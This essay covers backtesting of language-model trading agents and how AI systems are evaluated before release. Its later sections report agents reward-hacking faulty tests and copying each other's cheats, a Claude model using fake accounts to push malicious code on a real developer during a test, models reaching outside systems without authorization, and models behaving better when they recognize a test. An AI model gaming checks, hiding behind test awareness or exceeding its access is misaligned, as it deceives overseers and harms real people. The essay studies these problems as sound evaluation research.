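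Corrections for multiple trials also assume that the measured returns are correct. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that different backtesting programs can give the same strategy materially different Sharpe ratios, even if it passes every such correction. Running the strategy in a second program is an easy way to check for this.

Simulated price paths address a different limitation, which is that history provides only one real path. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish them from real data. A strategy that profits on the real path but on few of the artificial ones probably depended on the exact order of past events. A researcher can also run the whole search on random prices, as Bailey and colleagues did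 with their monthly rule, to see how high a Sharpe ratio the search produces by chance.

Researchers fit the simulator to the same historical data as the strategy, so it may reproduce accidental patterns and omit conditions that have not yet occurred. A simulator fitted only to calm years would probably have produced few months like March 2020 unless researchers added such months by hand.

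## Testing language-model traders on history they were trained on

Researchers and companies now build trading agents from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A program prompts the model with prices and news, then sends the model's buy and sell orders to a broker or a simulator. Many of these agents beat the market in backtests. But developers train LLMs on much of the public internet, so the training text of a 2025 model includes accounts of the March 2020 crash. If the model sells airline stocks in a simulation dated February 2020, it may be recalling the crash instead of forecasting it.

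Testing a language-model trader on history it was trained on risks look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the test date reaches the model and makes its results look better than they would be in real use. In ordinary backtests, leakage comes from data errors that a careful tester can find. An LLM can also store later information in its weights during training, and checking the input data won't reveal it. Testers most want to know how an agent would have handled crises such as 2008 or March 2020, but leakage is probably worst for those periods because people have written far more about them than about calm ones.

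### What the models remember

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall by giving a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and the model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. Asked about that next day, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The measure of recall is

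recall = P(up) + P(down)

Its average was clearly positive for the years in the training data, which ended in December 2023, and almost zero for 2024.

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for this, Gao and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall) + error

A positive d means forecasts are more accurate where the model remembers more, which is a sign of leakage. When the model judged news headlines, a forecast one step more favorable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

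Leakage is the likely reason, but heavily reported events are easier to remember and may also be easier to forecast from a headline. The effect disappeared in 2024, as it would if leakage were the cause. But recall was near zero for almost every stock that year, so the 2024 data could hardly have shown the effect whatever its cause.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that a language model recalled past stock moves well, but that this did not improve its forecasts. With no data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. But when it forecast from market data, adding the companies' real names did not help. This result comes from one model and one kind of prompt, and a different prompt might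 draw out more of what the model remembers.

### Before and after the training cutoff

The most obvious check is to compare an agent's results before and after its model's training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, did this for five published agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.79 percent in the first period and 13.35 percent in the second, but the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the second. The paper overstates this drop when it says that returns collapsed to "a statistical zero".

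Leakage is only one possible cause. In this invented example, an agent beats the market before the cutoff and trails it afterward:

| | Year before cutoff | Year after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | +30% | +10% |
| Market | +14% | +13% |
| Difference | +16 points | −3 points |

The agent's result relative to the market has worsened by 19 points. Suppose it mostly held technology stocks, and an index of those stocks beat the market by 9 points in the first year and trailed it by 1 point in the second. The change in the market would then explain 10 of the 19 points.

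The other 9 points could be leakage or chance. In Wang's tests, the part of a year's return that market and style exposure could not explain had a standard error of about 7.2 points. The difference between two such years has a standard error of √(7.2² + 7.2²) = 10.2 points, so a drop of 9 points is less than one standard error. The tester would need about five years on each side of the cutoff for the drop to reach two standard errors, and by then the model would be long out of date.

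The same limits apply to *Profit Mirage*. Although market returns were equal in 2021 and 2024, different kinds of stocks may have done well in each year. All five agents did worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they were not five independent tests because they shared one model, one pool of stocks and one pair of periods. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, also point out that a drop in performance after the cutoff is not enough by itself to establish memorization.

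Another experiment in *Profit Mirage* gives more direct evidence that leakage can inflate test scores. The researchers trained two small models further on stock data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 percent for one and from 55 to 77 percent for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. The experiment does not measure how much leakage affects the models people use.

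The cutoff date is also uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues report that GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information on events after October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a US-Chinese summit that month. The answer may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed the meeting in October. The researchers suggest testing only on events at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release.

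*FinCosmos* (2026) reports that a model's knowledge can also end earlier than its developer states, sometimes by months. Some of the "before" period is then free of leakage, which makes the comparison with the "after" period less clear. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates the real boundary by asking financial questions about each month and finding where accuracy declines.

### Hiding names and changing facts

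A tester can instead try to stop the model from recognizing the period. In Wang's "blind" runs, stocks had labels such as S01, days had numbers instead of dates, and every price started at 100. The program also removed company names, well-known products and dates from the headlines. In 43 pairs of runs, showing the agents the real names raised the return by an average of 1.3 points, mainly because they then held more stock.

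Masking test data probably works worst in a crisis. In early 2020, US stocks lost a third of their value in 23 trading days. A model that sees such a fall alongside headlines about a pandemic can recognize the period without a date. Removing those headlines would also remove information that real traders had. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that masking may damage the meaning of a text. It also cites research that found that telling a model to ignore later events is unreliable.

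A tester can also change the facts and see whether the decision changes. For Kodak, the altered headline might say that the government had refused the loan. A model that still predicts a large rise is probably relying on memory. *Profit Mirage* removed or altered events, prices and company data for ten well-known stocks at 30 points in time each. The five agents did not change 69 to 82 percent of their predictions.

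Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions should have changed. An agent that always said "hold" would score 100 percent without having memorized anything. A fairer test would use only changes that should reverse the decision, and would apply the same changes to dates after the training cutoff, when the model can't have memorized the outcomes.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes a correction that does not change the facts. It uses a prompt to draw out what the model has memorized, then subtracts that signal from the model's scores for possible answers. A rule sets how much to subtract for each company and date. However, this prompt may not draw out everything the model has memorized.

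### Models trained only on older text

The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the test period. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They also had to create new examples to teach the models to follow instructions, because the usual ones were written recently, by people or models, and could reveal later events.

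Each model classified the next year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. A simulated portfolio that bought after good news and sold short after bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model classified the headlines from all years, the ratio rose to 3.65, so leakage seems to have added about 14 percent to the ratio. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which used a different set of dated models, also found only modest leakage when predicting returns from news.

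Leakage may be greater in the larger models that people would use for trading. The *DatedGPT* models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and small models may remember less. In Wang's recall test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters recalled almost nothing about 2022, while the much larger one in Gao and colleagues' study was nearly certain about Kodak. Judging a single headline also gives a model less opportunity to use its memory than managing a portfolio through a crash.

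Language models trained only on text up to a fixed date can be tested on crises that came later. A model with a 2019 cutoff can trade through March 2020 without the outcome being in its training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained only on text up to 1999, which could also be tested on 2008. According to the paper, the date limit makes such models weaker than current ones. A good result on 2008 would show what the 1999 model can do, but a bank planning to use a current model would still have no leakage-free test of it on that crisis.

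### Leaks through the data

Even a model with no training data from the test period can receive future information through its inputs. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and sold it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade in 2026 when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date. Many of those headlines came out after the market had closed, so the backtest was trading at prices from before the news. The rule lost 0.07 percent when each trade had to wait for the next market opening.

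To find such leaks, Wang's program replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded answers. If any earlier prompt changes, future data has leaked into it. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were days the agent traded. When the days were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs. The check cannot detect future information stored in the model's weights.

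Search rankings may also give agents that search the web hints of later events, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked prominently. Even if the pages were old, their ranking probably reflected what became important in 2020.

The choice of test questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester uses only questions with known answers, the answer must be "no". Choosing today's famous stocks for a test has a similar effect. The 56 large companies in Wang's study returned an average of 40.1 percent in 2020, compared with 17.2 percent for an S&P 500 fund, partly because Wang chose companies that are large today.

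### Rising and falling markets

The agents' advantage has mostly disappeared in longer tests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing system called FINSABER and used it on two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. The paper first repeated an earlier test on four stocks over six months. FinMem's developers had reported a 62 percent return on Tesla, but the new runs returned 5 or 20 percent, depending on the model.

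The researchers then extended the test to 2004 to 2024 and chose stocks from the S&P 500's membership at the time, including companies that later disappeared. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the return left over after accounting for exposure to the market. These are the average Sharpe ratios in years when the index rose or fell by at least 20 percent:

| Strategy | Strongly rising years | Strongly falling years |
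|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The study concludes that the agents were too cautious in good markets and too aggressive in bad ones. The evidence for the second claim is limited, because 2008 was probably the only year in the test with a fall that large. By this definition, 2020 counts as a sideways year, since the index recovered from its crash.

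FINSABER did not remove leakage. Leakage should have helped the agents, so their poor results are stronger evidence than good results would have been. Like Wang's recall test, these results also suggest that models do not automatically turn what they remember into profitable trades.

Wang's study covers 91 runs of six newer models, which made decisions every fifth trading day. The table shows the range of the models' average returns in blind runs, next to a simple rule that follows price trends:

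| Period | S&P 500 fund | LLM agents | Trend rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2 January to 11 November 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |

The agents lost less than the market in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash. This seems to contradict FINSABER's finding of too much aggression. In 2020 they held 69 percent in stocks at the February peak, 14 percent at the March low and 42 percent at the end of June. They sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery, even though every model's training data extended past 2020.

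No run had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1. The agents' trades did about as well as random choices from the same industry on the same day. A single run is weak evidence, because two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

Most published tests are too short to reveal such weaknesses. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 hand-picked papers on LLM trading. Ten used real market prices and gave clear dates, but eight of those had no continuous test lasting a year or more. Model memory was relevant to 16 of the 18 papers, and 11 of those disclosed nothing about it.

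### Live trials

A live trial cannot leak future prices to the model, because they do not exist yet. But each day happens only once, so a tester cannot rerun the trial with a new model or choose to include a crash. The first trials were short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and left out fees. Fifty trading days are a fifth of a year, so an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2, and even an excellent result could be luck. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported on two months of daily trading in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies.

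Later trials came closer to real use. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that began on 19 November 2025 and gave each agent $10,000 of simulated money to trade US stocks every hour. In Alpha Arena, run by the US research lab Nof1, each model trades real money with no human intervention, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

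Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) present the largest record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a study of two platforms they built. On the first, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, and 16.2 percent finished with a profit. The conditions were harsh, with a 2.3 percent fee on every trade and only 12 highly speculative tokens to choose from.

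The effective sample is also much smaller than 3,505, because all the agents ran on the same model, and 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour on 1 March. As with the stock funds of August 2007, a backtest of one such agent on past prices would not include the effect of the others' orders.

On the second platform, 500 to 599 agents traded for 69 days from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In the last four days, 41 percent of their completed trades made money, compared with 50 percent for ordinary traders on the same exchange. The comparison group came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favor successful traders. But the simulated trades assumed agents could always trade at the current price, which made their results look better.

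The agents also ignored risk when they decided how much to borrow. Their median leverage was 5:1 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. The platform closed 0.7 percent of positions by force in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3 percent in the most volatile sixth, because losses had used up the collateral. A tester could have found the problem without waiting for a crisis by giving an agent the same trade at two levels of volatility and comparing the leverage it chose.

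None of the 2026 trials tested how an agent would trade US stocks in a crash. The largest fall in the S&P 500 fund between January and 11 November was 8.9 percent, compared with 33.7 percent in 2020.

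## Testing AI systems before deployment

A pre-deployment evaluation is the set of tests a developer uses to decide whether to release an AI system. For example, a company that has built a coding agent may give it several hundred programming problems, ask it to break into a simulated computer network, and check whether it lies about its work. The company then relies on the results to judge how the agent will behave in millions of untested uses, much as a bank relies on a backtest to judge how a model will perform on the next year's trades.

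| | Backtest | Pre-deployment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered | Those in the historical record | Any that the testers think of and can build |
| Wait for a new outcome | A day for VaR, up to two years for a loan | Often minutes, if a program can grade the result |
| Effect on surroundings | None, because past prices and borrowers cannot react | Agents can influence one another and sometimes reach real systems |
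| Can the system recognize a test? | A credit or VaR model cannot | A language model often can |

AI testers can choose the test conditions and get results quickly, which mortgage lenders could not do in 2006. But a quick test may measure the wrong thing, and an agent's behavior may depend on other agents or on whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

### A benchmark that lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. It solves the problem if its fix passes tests it cannot see. For about 18 months, developers widely used the score to measure progress in coding.

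OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this coding benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. The company also tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts word for word. This is the same kind of look-ahead leakage that affects language-model traders.

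Flawed problems lower the score, while memorized answers raise it. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that had not memorized the answers could hardly score much above 84 percent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. At 80.9 percent, flawed problems could account for most of the remaining failures, and memorized answers for some of the successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a memorized detail from the project's later release notes.

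Scores also depend on the setup around the model. In February 2026, the research institute Epoch AI upgraded the tools, the test environment and the limits on how much text a model could process in its SWE-bench Verified runs. The same models scored significantly higher when retested. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the page where it reports its results.

Even a repair that validly passes the tests may not be useful. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many. Like comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, this checks a quick measure against something closer to what users want. But the reviewers covered only 95 of the 500 problems and did not put the repairs to use. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, add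 that it is limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects, so even perfect grading would be little guide to larger jobs.

### Agents that copy one another

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's files, so what one agent does becomes part of the conditions the next one works in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how this affects reward hacking, which is passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task.

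Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that one input. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

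Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent did. A developer that tested agents only one at a time would have expected a rate of about 7 percent in use. If one agent in ten sees an accepted cheat, and the rest behave as they do alone, the rate is

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 94% = 15.7%

and every new accepted cheat adds to the number of agents that see one. As with crowding among stock funds, a test of one participant leaves out the effect of the others.

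Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round afterward to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents gave warnings, it reached only 12 percent.

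Vaid's experiments suggest that a tester can find much of this kind of misbehavior with one agent and the right file, but cannot learn from that test how far the cheating spreads. Vaid draws a broader conclusion, that evaluating agents in isolation misses the misbehavior. In several of the experiments, no teammates were running, and the agent saw a record that Vaid had prepared beforehand. One added sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat although they saw nobody else's work.

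The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of the models may depend on the task, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and most experiments started with a planted cheat, so the results do not measure how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary work.

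### Tests that reach real systems

A test of an AI agent can do harm, unlike a backtest, which cannot lose a bank money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

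The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21 percent, does not predict how often a released model would do the same, because Anthropic releases its general models with the safeguards on. But the runs show that a more realistic test, while better at predicting real behavior, also gives the agent more opportunity to do damage, a conflict that bank testers never faced.

A test can become realistic by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

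### Tests that the system can recognize

A credit model gives the same applicant the same score in a test and in real use, but a language model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent recognizes nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it treats as real. The measured rate of misbehavior is then 0.1 × 10% = 1 percent. If the agent never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in use is 10 percent. Running more trials would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10 percent.

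Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Training can cause a similar problem even if the model doesn't recognize the test. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on the published tests of alignment, which is how well a model's aims match what its developer intended. A company that adjusts its model until it scores well is much like a researcher who keeps the trading rule with the best backtest.

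### Conditions that testers invent

AI developers can reply that financial backtests failed mainly because they had too little history, and that AI tests need not have this problem. Banks had one crisis in 2007 to 2009 and could not rerun it with different house prices, whereas AI testers can change one detail of a situation and run it again a hundred times. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Khandani and Lo, by contrast, had to infer from stock prices what happened in August 2007, and they could not test their explanation by removing the forced sale.

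This is a large advantage, and it means that a better test would have caught many AI failures. But somebody still has to think of the right condition and take it seriously, which UBS failed to do in its stress tests. The invented situation also has to be hard for the model to distinguish from real use, or the test measures only how the model behaves in tests.

Invented tests also don't show how common each condition is. Vaid's result is the cheating rate among agents that see an accepted cheat. To predict the overall rate, a company also needs to know what share of its agents will see one, and it can learn that only from records of real use.

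### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers run a system 1,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3 percent

so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. For other numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

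That limit applies only to conditions like those tested. If a share u of real use is unlike the test and fails at a rate q, then

overall failure rate = (1 − u) × p + u × q

Suppose 5 percent of real use is unlike the test, and the system fails in 20 percent of those cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The testers would have expected at most about 3,000. Another 99,000 trials of the same kind without a failure would lower their upper limit on the failure rate to 0.003 percent, but would not change the true rate.

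A thousand trials chosen at random from real use would have included about 50 of the unusual cases, and the chance that none of the thousand failed would have been about one in 23,000. The testers ran enough trials but chose them from the wrong set. Before release, testers have no real use of the new system to choose from, though they can replay requests that users sent to an earlier one.

Repeated trials can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases, which implies a cheating rate below 3.5 percent if the cases are independent. But most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems, with six runs of each. If the problem alone determines whether a model cheats, 84 such cases provide no more evidence than 14 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 19 percent. The right limit is probably between the two. The same difficulty arises in credit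 models when loan defaults are correlated.

### Stating when a result stops being valid

The mortgage models of 2005 depended on an unwritten assumption that house prices would keep rising. An AI developer can write down the conditions under which its test results hold. Anthropic did so in a 2025 assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage its work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the assessment also covered future models "within a specified scope of applicability".

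Judgments about the safety of AI systems can also depend heavily on such conditions. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to safeguards and training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. Their review was also fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report.

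Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether AI systems that automate research could lead to a catastrophe. METR had much more access to internal information this time, and again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Even with this access, it could not be sure whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but found it plausible that they had.

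One difficulty is that testers run out of hard tests. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, most tests of autonomous work had become too easy, and Anthropic's judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

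There is direct evidence that AI test results depend on conditions that can stop holding within months. It is less certain that writing these conditions down would make a developer act when they no longer hold, especially if nobody can measure them.

### New problems, harsh scenarios and simple rivals

The evidence is strongest for out-of-time tests. All three models that OpenAI probed had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, so a fair test needs problems that were not public when the model was trained. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of leakage, and is also investing in privately written tests.

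Testing an AI system on problems newer than its training data guards against memorized answers, but may not show how the system will perform when conditions change. A software bug from last month probably resembles one from two years ago, just as the newest mortgage data in early 2007 still came from good years.

Vaid's experiments are good evidence that a single invented condition in a stress scenario can change a result completely. Finance offers only an analogy for whether testers will choose the conditions that matter, and its record is mixed. The investment bank's 2005 scenarios included a fall in house prices, but the Fed's 2022 scenario left out the rise in interest rates. AI testers can run far more scenarios than a bank supervisor can, which should help, but those scenarios may all resemble failures that someone has already seen.

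Comparison with a simple model showed that banks' VaR adjusted more slowly than necessary in 2007 to 2009. AI testers already make similar comparisons. METR compared Mythos 5 with an early version of its predecessor on the same tasks, and Epoch AI retested older models after upgrading its tools, to separate the effect of better tools from that of better models. For an AI system that approves loans, the obvious comparison is a logistic regression applied to the same applicants. The method needs little adaptation, but the simple model can fail along with the complex one, as happened with VaR in March 2020.

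### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a developer offers a system to a small group of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This addresses the main weakness of the 1,000 clean trials, because the first users run the system under conditions the developer did not choose. If a kind of failure that never appeared in testing occurs in 1 percent of real uses, the developer has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in the first 300.

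The calculation assumes that the unusual 5 percent of cases arrive steadily, for example because one user in 20 has an unusual request. If those cases all fall in one month out of 20, as they might in a financial crisis, a one-month trial has a 95 percent chance of missing them. A lender that had tried a new model on a few borrowers in 2004 would have seen good results for two years.

A small trial can also miss effects that depend on scale or time. In Vaid's networks, a trial that ended after the first round would have found 11 percent of agents cheating instead of 30 percent. If a developer keeps updating its model during a staged release, the early results may not apply to the later version, as with AIMCo's VOLTS strategy.

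Neither Vaid nor METR compared a staged release with an immediate one, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on these analogies.

### Triggers and responses fixed in advance

The Basel count of exceptions links the number of failures to a penalty known beforehand. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose the developer states that its system fails in at most 0.3 percent of uses, and promises to suspend the system if it finds eight or more failures in 1,000 uses. The chance of a needless suspension is about 1 percent if the true failure rate is 0.3 percent, and the chance of suspension rises to 78 percent if the true rate is 1 percent.

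These figures assume that the developer detects every failure, but an AI agent's failure may go unnoticed in a transcript. If the developer detects only half of the failures, the chance of suspending the system with the 1 percent rate drops from 78 to 13 percent. Banks don't have this problem with VaR, because their accounts record every trading loss.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows how hard detection can be. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. But a search with only a 47 percent chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already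 knew of these four when it designed the search. It could measure the detection rate better by planting more incidents, as Wang planted leaks in trading data.

Monitoring also works only on the traffic it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on one stream of conversations for eleven months. The same article mentions an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. An evaluation required only before public release would not cover such a model. This is one reason to prefer periodic, company-wide assessments, which METR (2026) considers much more promising for risks from misalignment.

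A fixed response is useful only if the developer keeps to it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Nathan Calvin, a critic, objected that Anthropic's current safety policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Bank regulators relied on similar flexibility when they waived the VaR penalties in March 2020. Flexibility is valuable when a rule does not fit the situation. But a developer that sets its own rules also decides when to waive them, under pressure from competitors, whereas a bank needs its regulator to waive the penalty.

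### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these practices for credit models. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. When the European Commission first proposed to delay the rules, Euronews (2025) gave assessing loan applications as one example of what they cover.

The EU's obligations for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), or on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that fall under EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). As of early December 2026, lenders in the EU therefore have another year before the rules apply to their credit models.

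From then on, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. A lender that buys its model from another company must monitor how the model works and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

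The Act sets no equivalent of the Basel zones, so each provider has to decide how many errors are too many. It focuses mainly on harm to the people a system assesses. A model that wrongly rejects a group of applicants causes the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. But a model that predicts half the defaults that occur may hurt mainly the lender, and bank supervisors would have to deal with it under their own rules.

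The high-risk rules generally apply to systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterward. A lender could therefore keep using an unchanged model from 2027 without the Act's monitoring duty, even though an older model is more likely to encounter conditions missing from its data.
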